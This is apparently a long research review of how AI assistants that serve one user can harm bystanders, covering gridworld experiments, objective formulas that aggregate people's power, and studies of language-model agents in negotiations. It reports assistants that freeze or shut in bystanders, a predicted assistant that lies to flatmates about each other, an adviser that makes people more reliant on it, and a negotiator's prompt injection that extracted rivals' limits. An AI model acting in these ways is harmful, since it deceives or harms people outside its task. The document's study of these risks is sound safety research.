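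On this reading, the assistant that knows the user's goal and can freeze people is the only one in the table that clearly harms bystanders in most layouts. It harms them in at least 92% of layouts, subject to sampling error. The evidence for harm is much weaker for the three other assistants with positive numbers. Compared with a random assistant, the assistants that maximise empowerment from a distance seem to benefit the bystander more often than not.

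The assistant tends to help the bystander as well as the user because both walk through the same small grid, so clearing space for one often clears it for the other. But helping on average does nothing for the bystanders who lose. The bystander loses in 27% of layouts, and without knowing the sizes of those losses, we can't tell whether the harm is negligible or severe.

### The random assistant as a standard

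The choice of reference policy also matters. An assistant that moves boxes at random keeps rearranging the grid, so the bystander can't count on any path staying open. This lowers the bystander's empowerment, because the same steps lead to different places depending on what the assistant does. A trained assistant can look good by comparison just because it leaves the boxes alone once it has arranged them.

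Random freezing lowers the standard further. Suppose one in ten of a random assistant's actions is a freeze, and each freeze lasts four steps. The bystander can then move only if none of the assistant's last four actions was a freeze, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. So the bystander cannot move about a third of the time.

An assistant that froze the bystander only a tenth of the time would look like an improvement on random freezing, although most people would object to it. The 27% for the assistant that can freeze people and maximises empowerment could therefore be much higher if the comparison were with an assistant that does nothing. The random baseline also makes the 96% more striking, because an assistant that knew its user's goal nearly always left the bystander with even less control than random freezing did.

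### Why knowing the goal could make things worse

An assistant that knows the user's goal only needs to open one path to it. It has no reason to clear the rest of the grid, and it can put the boxes it moves anywhere off that path, including in front of the bystander. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment does better the more of the grid the user can reach, so it has a reason to keep the whole grid open, and the bystander benefits from some of that space.

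This probably also explains much of the difference in freezing. Once the user has a clear path to a known goal, the bystander may be the only thing that could still delay them. The assistant then has no more useful move to make, so it loses nothing by freezing the bystander. An assistant that maximises empowerment will often have another box to move, and each freeze uses up a turn. A bystander frozen in a narrow passage can also block the user for several steps. In the hand-designed grid, freezing did raise the user's empowerment, so whether freezing is worthwhile evidently depends on the layout.

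If this explanation is right, the assistant that knows the goal should freeze the bystander mostly when the user's path is already clear. One could check this by recording everyone's position each time the assistant used the ability.

The choice of measure may also favour one of the assistants. Yang and colleagues judge both by the bystander's empowerment, and one of them is trained to maximise empowerment, although for the user. The options it creates on the grid tend to raise the bystander's empowerment as well. Suppose the assistant that knows the user's goal closes three squares the bystander never wanted to visit, and the other assistant closes only the square the bystander was heading for. The first bystander loses more empowerment, but the second is probably worse off. Counting how many goals the bystander reaches under each assistant would show whether the ranking holds.

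### Ignorance or partiality

In the November version, Yang and colleagues argued that their results challenge the assumption that goal-agnostic objectives are inherently safer than goal-directed ones. But all four objectives they tested were goal-agnostic, so they had no goal-directed assistant for comparison.

In the later comparison, knowing the user's goal didn't make the assistant harm the bystander less often with any of the four sets of abilities. With two of them, the assistant that knew the goal harmed the bystander much more often. This suggests that ignorance of the goal wasn't the main cause of the harm. The old title attributed the harm to empowerment, and the new one attributes it to assisting one person. The abstract changed in the same way and now describes an assistant that works for one user's benefit.

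Not knowing the user's goal could still cause some of the harm. In some layouts, such as the one with the box in the corridor, an assistant that maximises empowerment may block the bystander to give the user options they don't need. The overall rates can hide such cases because losses in other layouts offset them.

When the assistants could freeze people, the one that knew the goal avoided harming the bystander in only 4% of layouts. The other did harm in 27%, so both must have done harm in at least 23% of layouts. In the other rows, the overlap could be much smaller. When the assistants could move any box from a distance, the harm rates were 31% and 58%. These add up to less than 100%, so in principle the two assistants could have harmed the bystander in entirely different layouts.

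It helps to separate what an assistant knows from whom it serves:

| | Serves only the user | Serves the user and the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the goals | Maximises the user's empowerment | Maximises joint empowerment |
| Knows the goals | Works towards the user's goal | Works towards both people's goals |

The random layouts compare the two assistants on the left and show that knowing the goal isn't enough to protect the bystander. This doesn't quite prove that serving one person causes the harm. Testing that requires comparing an assistant on the left with one on the right to see whether the harm goes away. The November version includes one such test, in which adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective removed most of the harm in the hallway. Heitzig and Potham likewise design their objective to ignore people's actual goals but count everyone's power.

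So the evidence, like the theory in the previous sections, favours partiality as the main cause. The comparison suggests that replacing goal-agnostic objectives with better goal inference wouldn't make bystanders safer, but it does not show that goal-agnostic objectives are safe for them.

### Boxed-in users and people who never adapt

The random layouts are not representative of situations in general, because the program that generates them always starts with the user boxed in. The assistant has to move a box before the user can go anywhere, and there is often no harmless place to put it in a grid of 25 squares that also holds three agents or two people and some walls, whereas there nearly always is in a large office with one stray box.

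This choice is defensible, since people usually ask for help when something is in their way. If the users could already walk freely, the assistants would mostly have nothing to do. But the rates therefore apply to crowded places where the user is stuck, and nobody knows how often homes, hospitals or offices are like that. The simulations also have just one bystander. With ten, the same misplaced box could harm more people, or the user could depend on more of them.

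A more serious limitation is that the simulated people in the current version follow a fixed program that plans a path to the goal. They can walk around a box, but they can't ask the assistant to stop blocking the hallway, or learn that it tends to do so and leave earlier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may adapt, but they kept the behaviour fixed so that any change in the bystander's empowerment would come from the assistant.

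It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. A bystander who adapts might avoid some of the harm, and one who complained to the user might avoid most of it. But people can also adapt in ways that make them worse off, such as avoiding the hallway even after the assistant has moved the box.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical example of harm that a study with fixed people would miss. The paper is about one person and an AI that only gives advice, with no bystander. At each step, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The advice itself changes ε:

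new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message encourages reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If δ = 0 and every message has η = 0.1, a person who starts out ignoring the advice follows it 10% of the time after one message, 19% after two and about 65% after ten.

In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser that earns approval in every round does best by simply answering the questions if the conversation lasts fifteen rounds, but if it lasts sixteen, the best strategy includes making the person more reliant. An experimenter who fixed ε at the start or stopped after fifteen rounds would miss this. Assistants in a shared building might have similar effects on the people around them, but Disempower-Grid can't currently detect them.

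Heitzig and Potham take a middle way between treating people's behaviour as fixed and fully modelling it as strategic. They assume that people can't see the robot's policy but do respond to what it has done so far. Under this assumption, a bystander could learn from a blocked hallway without working out what the assistant was trained to do.

Oberman also measures power differently, by what a person can still secure if the AI acts as harmfully as it can. Applying this measure to Disempower-Grid would shift attention from the assistant's objective to its abilities. A bystander whom the assistant can freeze at any moment can guarantee very little for themselves, even if the assistant never freezes them. Yang and colleagues measure only the effects of what the trained assistant actually does, so the same assistant can count as harmless under their measure. Their measure is better for comparing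 two objectives, but Oberman's may matter more to someone deciding whether to give a hospital robot control of the doors.

Oberman cites the 2025 conference abstract, but there don't seem to be any published replications of Disempower-Grid or replies to it, so all the rates come from one research group and one simulator. Checking them would take little computing time. In the November version, training the two people and an assistant on one layout with one objective took 55 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, one could run 400 layouts with both objectives in about 12 hours for each set of abilities, and compare the results with an assistant that does nothing as well as with a random one.

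## Adding other people's power to the objective

If assistants harm bystanders mainly because their objectives leave bystanders out, the obvious remedy is to include them. But it is hard to decide how to combine one person's options with another's. Researchers have tried several formulas, which differ a lot in what they allow an assistant to do to one person to benefit another.

### Joint empowerment

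The simplest formula adds the two people's totals:

J_U(π) + J_B(π)

J_B is the bystander's empowerment added up over time, as in the definition of disempowerment, and J_U is the same quantity for the user. This objective, called joint empowerment, doesn't include anyone's goals. Yang and colleagues credit it to a 2020 paper by van der Heiden and colleagues, who found that it helped agents coordinate on cooperative tasks.

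Yang and colleagues tested joint empowerment in the narrow hallway, on the 106 goal placements where the assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these placements and didn't change significantly in the other 48%. The bystander also earned significantly more reward than with the user-only assistant, and the user earned significantly less.

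The 52% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted the layouts by whether the bystander's empowerment had risen before testing whether the rise in the first group was significant. A group selected this way will nearly always show a gain. The two versions of the paper also differ on which group was larger. The November version lists 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which would be 48% and 52%.

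In the November version, the bystander's empowerment averaged 2.08% higher than with a random assistant in the layouts where it rose, and 0.59% lower in the others. The average gain over all 106 layouts was less than 1%. Joint empowerment therefore mostly returned the bystander to the level they would have had with a random assistant, which is much better than being shut in. However, all the layouts share one map, and the current version doesn't report the same test on its random layouts.

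### Whether the user's loss is a fair price

Yang and colleagues attribute the user's lower reward to a fundamental trade-off. But they also wrote that, in the same hallway, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. If so, it could have protected the bystander without lowering the user's reward, and the reward fell only because training didn't find that solution. Otherwise, stepping aside was less helpful to the user than they thought.

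If the trade-off is real, the user has less power than with an assistant that serves only the user, but part of that extra power came from shutting the bystander in. In the corridor example, an assistant that maximises joint empowerment moves the box aside, for a total of 3.58 bits, and the user gets 1.58 bits instead of 2. Giving the user the other 0.42 bits would have removed half of the bystander's options. We don't usually feel sorry for someone who loses this kind of advantage, such as a driver who can no longer park across a neighbour's gate. The user also still benefits from having the assistant. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues plot in detail, both people had more empowerment and more reward with joint empowerment than with a random assistant.

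Another part of the user's loss is harder to defend. A sum gives the assistant as much credit for helping the bystander as for not harming them, so the assistant may keep its user waiting while it clears a path for somebody who was never blocked. A user who paid for the assistant could reasonably object. The published test doesn't show how much of the loss comes from avoiding harm and how much comes from helping strangers. One could separate the two by training another assistant that loses points when the bystander ends up worse off but gains none when they end up better off.

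Like a group's total empowerment, a sum lets one person's large gain outweigh another person's severe loss. Suppose the assistant in the corridor example can also push the box against the bystander's own door, which opens up the rest of the floor. The user can then reach 16 places and the bystander only one. The total is 4 + 0 = 4 bits, compared with 1.58 + 2 = 3.58 bits for moving the box aside, so an assistant that maximises joint empowerment shuts the bystander in. A developer could give the bystander's bits more weight, but the assistant would change its choice only if they counted for more than about 1.21 times as much as the user's.

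### Considerate rewards

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed a family of objectives, one of which penalizes only losses. In the basic setting, an agent finishes its task and leaves the world in some state s′, and other people then use the same space. The agent may not know who they will be, but it has a list of value functions. Each value function V gives the total reward that somebody could expect from a given state, and p(V) is the probability that V is the right one.

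The agent receives its own reward multiplied by α₁ throughout. When it finishes, it also receives α₂ × F(s′), apart from discounting. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients, and they give several choices for F:

| Version | F(s′) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ p(V) × V(s′) | Rewards the agent for improving other people's average prospects |
| Worst case | the smallest V(s′) with p(V) > 0 | Rewards it for improving the worst prospects on the list |
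| Losses only | Σ p(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Penalises it for leaving anyone worse off than in the initial state s₀, with no credit for improvements |

They illustrate the difference with a doll that several agents will play with, each starting from its own entry point on the grid. With the expected value, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst case, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With losses only, it puts the doll back where it found it, because leaving it anywhere else would make the walk longer for one of them.

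The main experiments use Craft-World, a grid where agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. An agent that leaves with the key prevents the next agent from finishing. In one experiment, Alamdari and colleagues let two agents work at the same time and gave the first agent a share α₂ of the second agent's reward. Each agent loses 1 point for every step, and the second agent loses another 100 if it fails to make a box.

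| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With almost no weight on the other agent, the first agent leaves with the key. It loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key at any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. Above a weight of 1, the first agent waits and lets the second use the key first, which leaves the total unchanged.

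In this case, a very small weight captures the whole benefit. Equal weights, which Yang and colleagues used for joint empowerment, are exactly the point at which the first agent has no reason to prefer its own convenience to the other agent's. No single small weight is safe everywhere, though this case seems a good argument for giving bystanders a small weight and leaving most of the assistant's effort to its user. A very small weight is enough here only because the harm was so much larger than the loss from avoiding it. In the corridor example, the weight had to be above 0.42 to keep the box out of the corridor, and above 1.21 once the assistant could block the bystander's door.

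Penalising only losses doesn't fix the blocked door either. If the assistant measures the bystander's prospects in bits and weights them equally with the user's, moving the box aside still scores 1.58 + 2 = 3.58, because the bystander keeps what they had, while blocking the door scores 4 + 0 = 4. The rule removes the credit for helping strangers, which was the less defensible way the objective disadvantaged the user, but it still lets the assistant harm a bystander if the user gains enough.

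Putting a very large weight on one bystander can also make another worse off. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through a garden whose owner, one of the three, loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. With no weight on the owner, the first agent walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the remaining agent to take the long way too.

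These rewards aren't goal-agnostic, since the value functions describe what other people want. The description can be vague, because the list of value functions may cover many kinds of visitor, but somebody has to write the list. Alamdari and colleagues say they haven't addressed how to obtain a realistic one. They also note that different agents' rewards may have very different scales. This is the problem of comparing utilities again, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights.

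An agent that is penalized for its effects on others only when it finishes may prefer never to finish. For example, a robot that has made a mess of the kitchen might have a reason to keep cooking. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, future rewards aren't discounted and the agent is always able to finish.

The kitchen example comes from a follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a hypothetical robot chef in a shared student kitchen. The robot should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens away from other people's food. The follow-up has no new experiments, but it describes a version that comes closer to a goal-agnostic objective. The robot has a list of things people might want to do next, with the states from which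 someone could start each one. At the end, it receives a reward of α₂ times the probability that the next person can start what they came to do.

Suppose students are equally likely to cook any of five dishes, two of which need milk. A robot that uses up the milk loses 2/5 of α₂. If α₂ is 10, that is 4 points, so the robot will go to the shop if the trip loses it fewer than 4 points. Alamdari and colleagues suggest reading α₂ as a budget for what the robot will give up so that others can get started. This version needs only a list of tasks, not utilities. But a student who can start a lasagne may be unable to finish it, and the robot needs value functions again to account for that.

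### A sum that protects the weakest

Heitzig and Potham return to an assistant that doesn't know anyone's actual goals, but they change how its objective combines people's power, and they build that objective in layers.

The lowest layer is goal-attainment capability, C. For one person and one possible goal, C is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise, it is a discount factor γ_h times the expected value of C one step later. C is therefore the probability that the person reaches the goal, discounted for delay.

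The next layer is individual power, the measure that they use in place of empowerment:

I_h = log₂ Σ C_h(g)^ζ

The sum is over all the goals g that person h might have. The exponent ζ must be above 1, which makes unreliable options count for less, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while someone with four goals, each of which they would attain only half the time, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both people would have 1 bit.

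The assistant then combines everybody's power at a given moment:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I_h)

The sum is over people, and ξ is the inequality parameter. If ξ is 1 and all the goals are certain, each person contributes 1 divided by the number of goals they can attain. A person with one attainable goal adds 1 to the sum, a person with four adds 1/4, and a person with sixteen adds 1/16. The assistant tries to minimize this sum. If a person can attain four goals, giving them more lowers the sum by less than 1/4, however many are added, while leaving them with only one raises it by 3/4.

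The shape of this formula follows from a list of axioms. Some are standard in the economics of inequality. Anonymity means that it makes no difference who has how much power. Inequality aversion means that moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as they don't swap places. Two others are less common:

- **Disempowerment focus:** adding a person with unlimited power to the group leaves P unchanged.
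- **Delay invariance:** if everybody's goals became harder to attain by the same factor, the ranking of situations would stay the same.

Only the exponential form satisfies these axioms and a few technical conditions. One can also replace inequality aversion with an axiom called limited trade-off, under which some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful second person can make up for them.

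Here is the corridor example with the extra option, ignoring discounting. The plain sum is joint empowerment.

| Assistant's action | User's places | Bystander's places | Plain sum | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box | 1 | 4 | 2 | −0.32 | −0.903 |
| Push it into the corridor | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.42 | −0.851 |
| Move it aside | 3 | 4 | 3.58 | 0.78 | −0.821 |
| Push it against the bystander's door | 16 | 1 | 4 | −0.09 | −0.814 |

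With ξ = 1, the assistant moves the box aside and ranks blocking the door third. A developer could multiply the user's term by up to about 2.77 before the assistant would block the door. With the plain sum, the bystander's term needed extra weight to prevent that. A personal assistant using this formula could therefore favour its user quite strongly and still leave the bystander free, although Heitzig and Potham rule out such weights by requiring anonymity.

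The protection depends on ξ, and the axioms allow any value above 0. When ξ is below about 0.15, the assistant blocks the door, as in the last column. So an assistant can satisfy every axiom and still shut one person in to give another the rest of the floor. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, recommends a value of at least 1 to protect a person's last bit of power.

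Even ξ = 1 protects a person's last bit of power only in small groups. Suppose everybody has two options. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to k other people can make up for taking away one person's choice. With ξ = 1, that covers only one other person. With two others, the assistant would take the choice away if doing so gave each of them five options instead of two. Protecting one person's choice against gains to 1,000 others requires a ξ of about 10.

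But with ξ = 10, the formula gives almost no weight to anyone except the weakest. Raising one person from 1 bit to 1.1 bits counts for more than preventing 500 others from falling from 1,024 options to four. Most people would find that as hard to accept as the blocked door. Heitzig and Potham admit that their inequality aversion may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that everybody has some minimal rights.

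### Looking ahead and maximising softly

The moment-by-moment measure P still has to become an objective for the future. Heitzig and Potham define long-term power as

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^t × 2^(−η × P(sₜ)))^ρ]

The inner sum runs over all times t from now on, and E is the average over the ways the future could go. The discount factor γ_r determines how much the distant future matters. The parameter η does over time what ξ does between people, so a period in which people have very little power weighs more heavily than an equally long period in which they have a lot. The last parameter, ρ, determines how strongly the assistant avoids gambles with people's power. If ρ equals 1, the calculation is also easier, because the assistant can work backwards from the end one step at a time.

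The assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × Q), where Q is the long-term power that the action leads to, so it doesn't always pick the action with the highest Q. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They want it because any formula for power will miss something, and an assistant that maximised the formula without restraint might sacrifice whatever is missing.

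The softness can harm bystanders. Suppose the assistant in the table moves the box only once and all the other parameters are 1, so that Q is the same as P. With β = 1, it moves the box aside only 36% of the time and blocks the bystander's door 20% of the time. With β = 10, it moves the box aside 92% of the time and blocks the door 0.2% of the time. The axioms don't determine β, so developers have to choose it. The more they trust the formula, the higher the β they will want, but a low β also makes the assistant do more of what the formula correctly identifies as harmful.

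### Dividing money, and other predictions

Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant dividing money between two people to split it equally in most cases. Suppose each unit of money buys one more bit of power, perhaps because its owner can pay somebody to make one more independent choice on their behalf. With four units and ξ = 1, an equal split gives each person 2 bits, and P is 1. Giving all four units to one person leaves that person with 4 bits and the other with 0, and P is −0.09. An assistant that maximised the plain sum of their power would have no preference between the two splits, since the total is 4 bits either way.

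The prediction changes if a small amount of money is nearly useless. Suppose the only thing worth buying is a driving course that costs all four units and gives its owner 2 bits. An equal split then buys nothing and leaves P at −1. Paying for one person's course raises P to −0.32, so the assistant does that. If the two people start with equal power, the formula doesn't determine who should get the course, so the assistant could choose at random.

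They also expect the assistant to be reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, because the victim's loss would count for more than the attacker's gain. But they predict that it might mislead people about each other. For example, two flatmates might each be willing to clean the kitchen only if they believe the other will help. If neither is planning to, the assistant could raise both people's power by telling each that the other has already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant's own model predicts. They don't formally prove any of the three predictions, although the one about money follows fairly directly from the formula.

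### Whether ignorance of goals is good enough

Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. If they are right, an assistant could ignore people's goals as long as it took everyone's power into account, and the problem with empowering only the user is that it leaves out other people.

So far, the support for this is theoretical. Their August 2026 paper proves what the assistant would do in a few small situations, most with only one human. In one, the assistant offers a menu of moderate length, because people choose badly from a very long one. In another, it asks for confirmation before doing something irreversible. The paper leaves scalable methods and empirical tests to a companion paper. Proofs about such small situations can show that the objective gives the assistant good incentives, but not that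 an assistant trained on an imperfect model of a real office would do more good than one that simply asked people what they wanted.

The approach may also be less goal-agnostic than it appears. The assistant needs a set of possible goals for each person, and the formula counts every goal in the set equally. If each colour on the wall panel with 1,024 lamp colours is a separate goal, that panel scores higher than the one with four settings for heating and air, as it did with ordinary empowerment. If "a pleasant light" is one goal and each heating or air setting is another, the heating panel scores higher. The result therefore depends on how someone writes the list of goals, and they will have to consider what people want when they write it.

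Heitzig and Potham recognise that people could misspecify or manipulate the set of goals, since some goals come in many more variations than others. As an alternative, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. Then nobody has to choose a list, but every lamp colour that creates a distinct state becomes a goal again.

They also describe a compromise in which the assistant starts with all goals equally likely and updates the probabilities as it watches people, so that goals somebody probably has count for more. Its extremes are a pure empowerment objective and an assistance game. The compromise would deal with the lamp panel in a cold house. But the protection of bystanders would then depend partly on how well the assistant understood them, and an assistant usually sees much more of its user than of anyone else.

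### Who counts, and for how much

Anonymity suits a city-owned robot better than one that a person has bought. If the manager with the scheduling assistant has more options than her colleagues, an assistant that maximises P will find rooms for the colleagues first. With ten colleagues, even the plain sum gives her only one eleventh of the weight. She might accept this from a system that her company runs for everybody, but she probably wouldn't accept it from her own assistant, and she could switch to a competing product that served only her.

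Heitzig and Potham mention another way to use their measure that seems to fit personal assistants better. The assistant would pursue its user's goals, inferred as in an assistance game, but to protect everyone else, it could take only actions that don't lower aggregate power in the long run.

But the constraint doesn't protect the bystander in the corridor example. At the start, the user is stuck and the bystander has four options, so P is −0.32 with ξ = 1. Blocking the bystander's door leaves the bystander stuck and gives the user 16 options. This raises P to −0.09, so the constraint permits it. A higher ξ doesn't help, because one person is stuck both before and after, the free person has more options after, and anonymity means that P doesn't depend on who is stuck. If the user wants to go somewhere they can reach only if the door is blocked, the assistant will shut the bystander in.

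A rule that compared each bystander with their own starting point would forbid it. The losses-only reward makes the same comparison, but penalises losses instead of forbidding them. The rule would also protect anyone who started with too much. If the bystander had booked all three meeting rooms before the assistant arrived, the assistant could never take one back, while an assistant that maximised P would do so at once. Which rule is better depends on whether the starting position was fair, and none of the formulas includes that information.

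Somebody also has to decide whom the objective includes. Every person adds a positive amount to the sum inside P, so each new person lowers P, even if they are very powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with four options each have a P of 1, and when a third person with 16 options joins them, P falls to 0.83. An assistant that could influence who was in the building would have a reason to keep people out. The plain sum has the opposite tendency, because anyone with any options raises the total. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties of this kind, and questions about who counts as human, in very large settings, but the reason to exclude people already arises when a third person joins two others in an office.

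Finally, the assistant can't protect people it knows nothing about. Yang and colleagues warn that joint empowerment requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic with many bystanders. The fair aggregate also requires a model of how each person would act under each goal they might have. Heitzig and Potham hope to train such models mostly on statistics about people in general, so that the assistant wouldn't have to collect data on each person.

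General statistics will describe some people badly, though. An assistant using a model of the average person might assume that anybody can climb over a box in a hallway. It would then calculate that a bystander in a wheelchair loses no power when a box blocks the hallway. Adding that person's power to the objective wouldn't help them, because the assistant's estimate of it would be wrong.

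## Experiments with language-model agents that bargain or share resources

In experiments on bargaining and shared resources, researchers have given language-model agents instructions that state a goal, just as people who send an AI agent to buy a used car usually tell it to get the lowest possible price. These experiments test the broader part of the claim, that an objective can serve one person well but do harm once other people, or their agents, are involved. Because the instructions aren't goal-agnostic, the experiments can't show what happens when an assistant ignores goals, and any harm they find can't be explained by the agent not knowing what its principal wants.

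A language model that gets bad results in a group may simply be bad at the task. We can't tell from most of the experiments whether this is so, because they lack a single-principal baseline, in which the same model does the same task for one person and nobody else takes part.

### Haggling over one price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model negotiate with another over the price of real products, from electronics to houses. The buyer's agent was given the retail price and a budget, and had to get the lowest price it could. The seller's agent was given the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost, and had to make as much profit as it could. Each of nine models played both roles against every model, including itself, for 50 products with five budgets each, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

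To measure the effect of using a stronger model, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. The last column is calculated from the average payments in the paper, which give 2.2% for Qwen2.5-7B as the buyer rather than the printed 2.09%.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
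|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

People with a weak agent lost money whether they were buying or selling, but sellers lost much more. Zhu and colleagues say that the seller with GPT-3.5 "earns 14.13% less", but this is the fall in the price. The seller's profit falls by a larger percentage because the seller still has to pay for the goods. Suppose a product retails at $100 and costs the seller $80. At the discounts in the table, a seller with DeepSeek-R1 makes a profit of about $14 and a seller with GPT-3.5 makes less than $3.

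None of this makes the instruction misaligned for the two people as a group. Once they trade, the price only moves money between them, so the total stays the same. The seller has an agent too, and in this setting people want their agent to be partial. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a 75-task benchmark that tests whether an agent stays loyal to its principal while it talks to a counterparty with other interests.

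The total falls if the agents miss a worthwhile deal or make one they should have refused. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its principal's budget in about 12% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%. As sellers, they sold below cost in about 8% and 0.5% of cases, respectively. These look like failures of ability. One could check this by having the same agent shop at fixed prices, where it would still have to stay within its budget but would have nobody to haggle with.

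One of the errors would probably disappear in such a shop. When buyers had more money than the retail price, several models told the seller their budget, the seller raised its offer towards that figure, and the buyer accepted a price above retail. Revealing the budget is harmless, and often useful, when the agent talks only to its own principal or to a shop that can't change its prices, but it becomes expensive when the listener works for somebody else and can raise the price.

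### Trading real possessions

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each then got an agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees again. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

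People were assigned models at random, so this is better evidence on the effect of a stronger agent than most negotiation studies. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average (p = 0.030) and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less (p = 0.015). These are large effects, since the median price was $12. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both used Opus. That raw gap of $5.55 is more than twice either same-item effect, so some of it must come from differences in what people bought.

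In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant made fewer than six deals per run. There is no sign in the totals that the weaker agents reduced trading overall. The four runs produced 782 deals. The real run had 186 of them, and the other three averaged slightly more, about 199. Some of the Opus agents' extra deals may have been ones that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

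The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference. Still, a company that judged its agents by customer satisfaction would probably not have found the price difference.

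The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and they traded with colleagues. Strangers with more at stake might bargain differently. Anthropic's experiment has no single-principal baseline either, but the random assignment partly compensates by showing that a person's result depends on whether the other side's agent is stronger, even when the instructions and goods stay the same.

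### When a tough agent shrinks the total

Most negotiations involve more than a price, and in these an agent whose goal is to "get my client the best deal" can reduce the total value the two sides have to share. Suppose a landlord and a tenant must agree on the lease length and move-in date. The landlord values a long lease at 10 points and a late date at 2. The tenant values an early date at 10 and a short lease at 2.

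| Agreement | Landlord | Tenant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference on both | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Long lease, early date | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Long lease, late date | 12 | 0 | 12 |

An agent that insists on winning both issues can raise the landlord's score by 2 points and lower the tenant's by 10. It also risks getting nothing, because a tenant who gains nothing from the lease has no reason to sign it.

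In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent negotiated with every other. The roughly 120,000 negotiations covered the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, so the results depend on the instructions and not on which side had the stronger model.

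The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. In multi-issue negotiations that ended in a deal, agents with more dominant instructions earned more points for their own side, but the two sides earned fewer points in total. This pattern, shown in the last row of the table, is the most direct evidence from these bargaining studies that a partial objective can make a group worse off.

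However, this result depends on leaving out failed negotiations. Warm agents got less than other agents from the deals they reached, but they reached deals more often. When failed negotiations are counted, warm agents earned more for their own side and produced more in total. So a principal who wants the best outcome may be better off with an agent that doesn't push too hard, and in that case what is good for the principal is also good for the other side.

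The entrant whose agent claimed the most value used prompt injection, text that a model mistakes for a command, to make opposing agents reveal what they were willing to offer. Those agents' ratings of the experience were among the lowest 4% in the competition. The overall winner told its agent to analyse both sides' priorities before starting and to keep this analysis hidden. That agent ranked near the top for its own side's points, both sides' combined points and the other side's satisfaction.

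The entrants chose their own instructions, so warmth may be correlated with other traits, such as more careful writing. A useful baseline would be to give one agent both sides' point values and ask it for the agreement with the highest total. If GPT-4o-mini can find that agreement, the lost value comes from conflicting objectives and hidden information; otherwise, some of the loss comes from bad arithmetic.

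In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence against the competition's results. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average (p = 0.778), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore still save a buyer as much as having Opus instead of Haiku. Most of the deals were also about a single price, so toughness could lose a deal but couldn't reduce the total value of a completed one.

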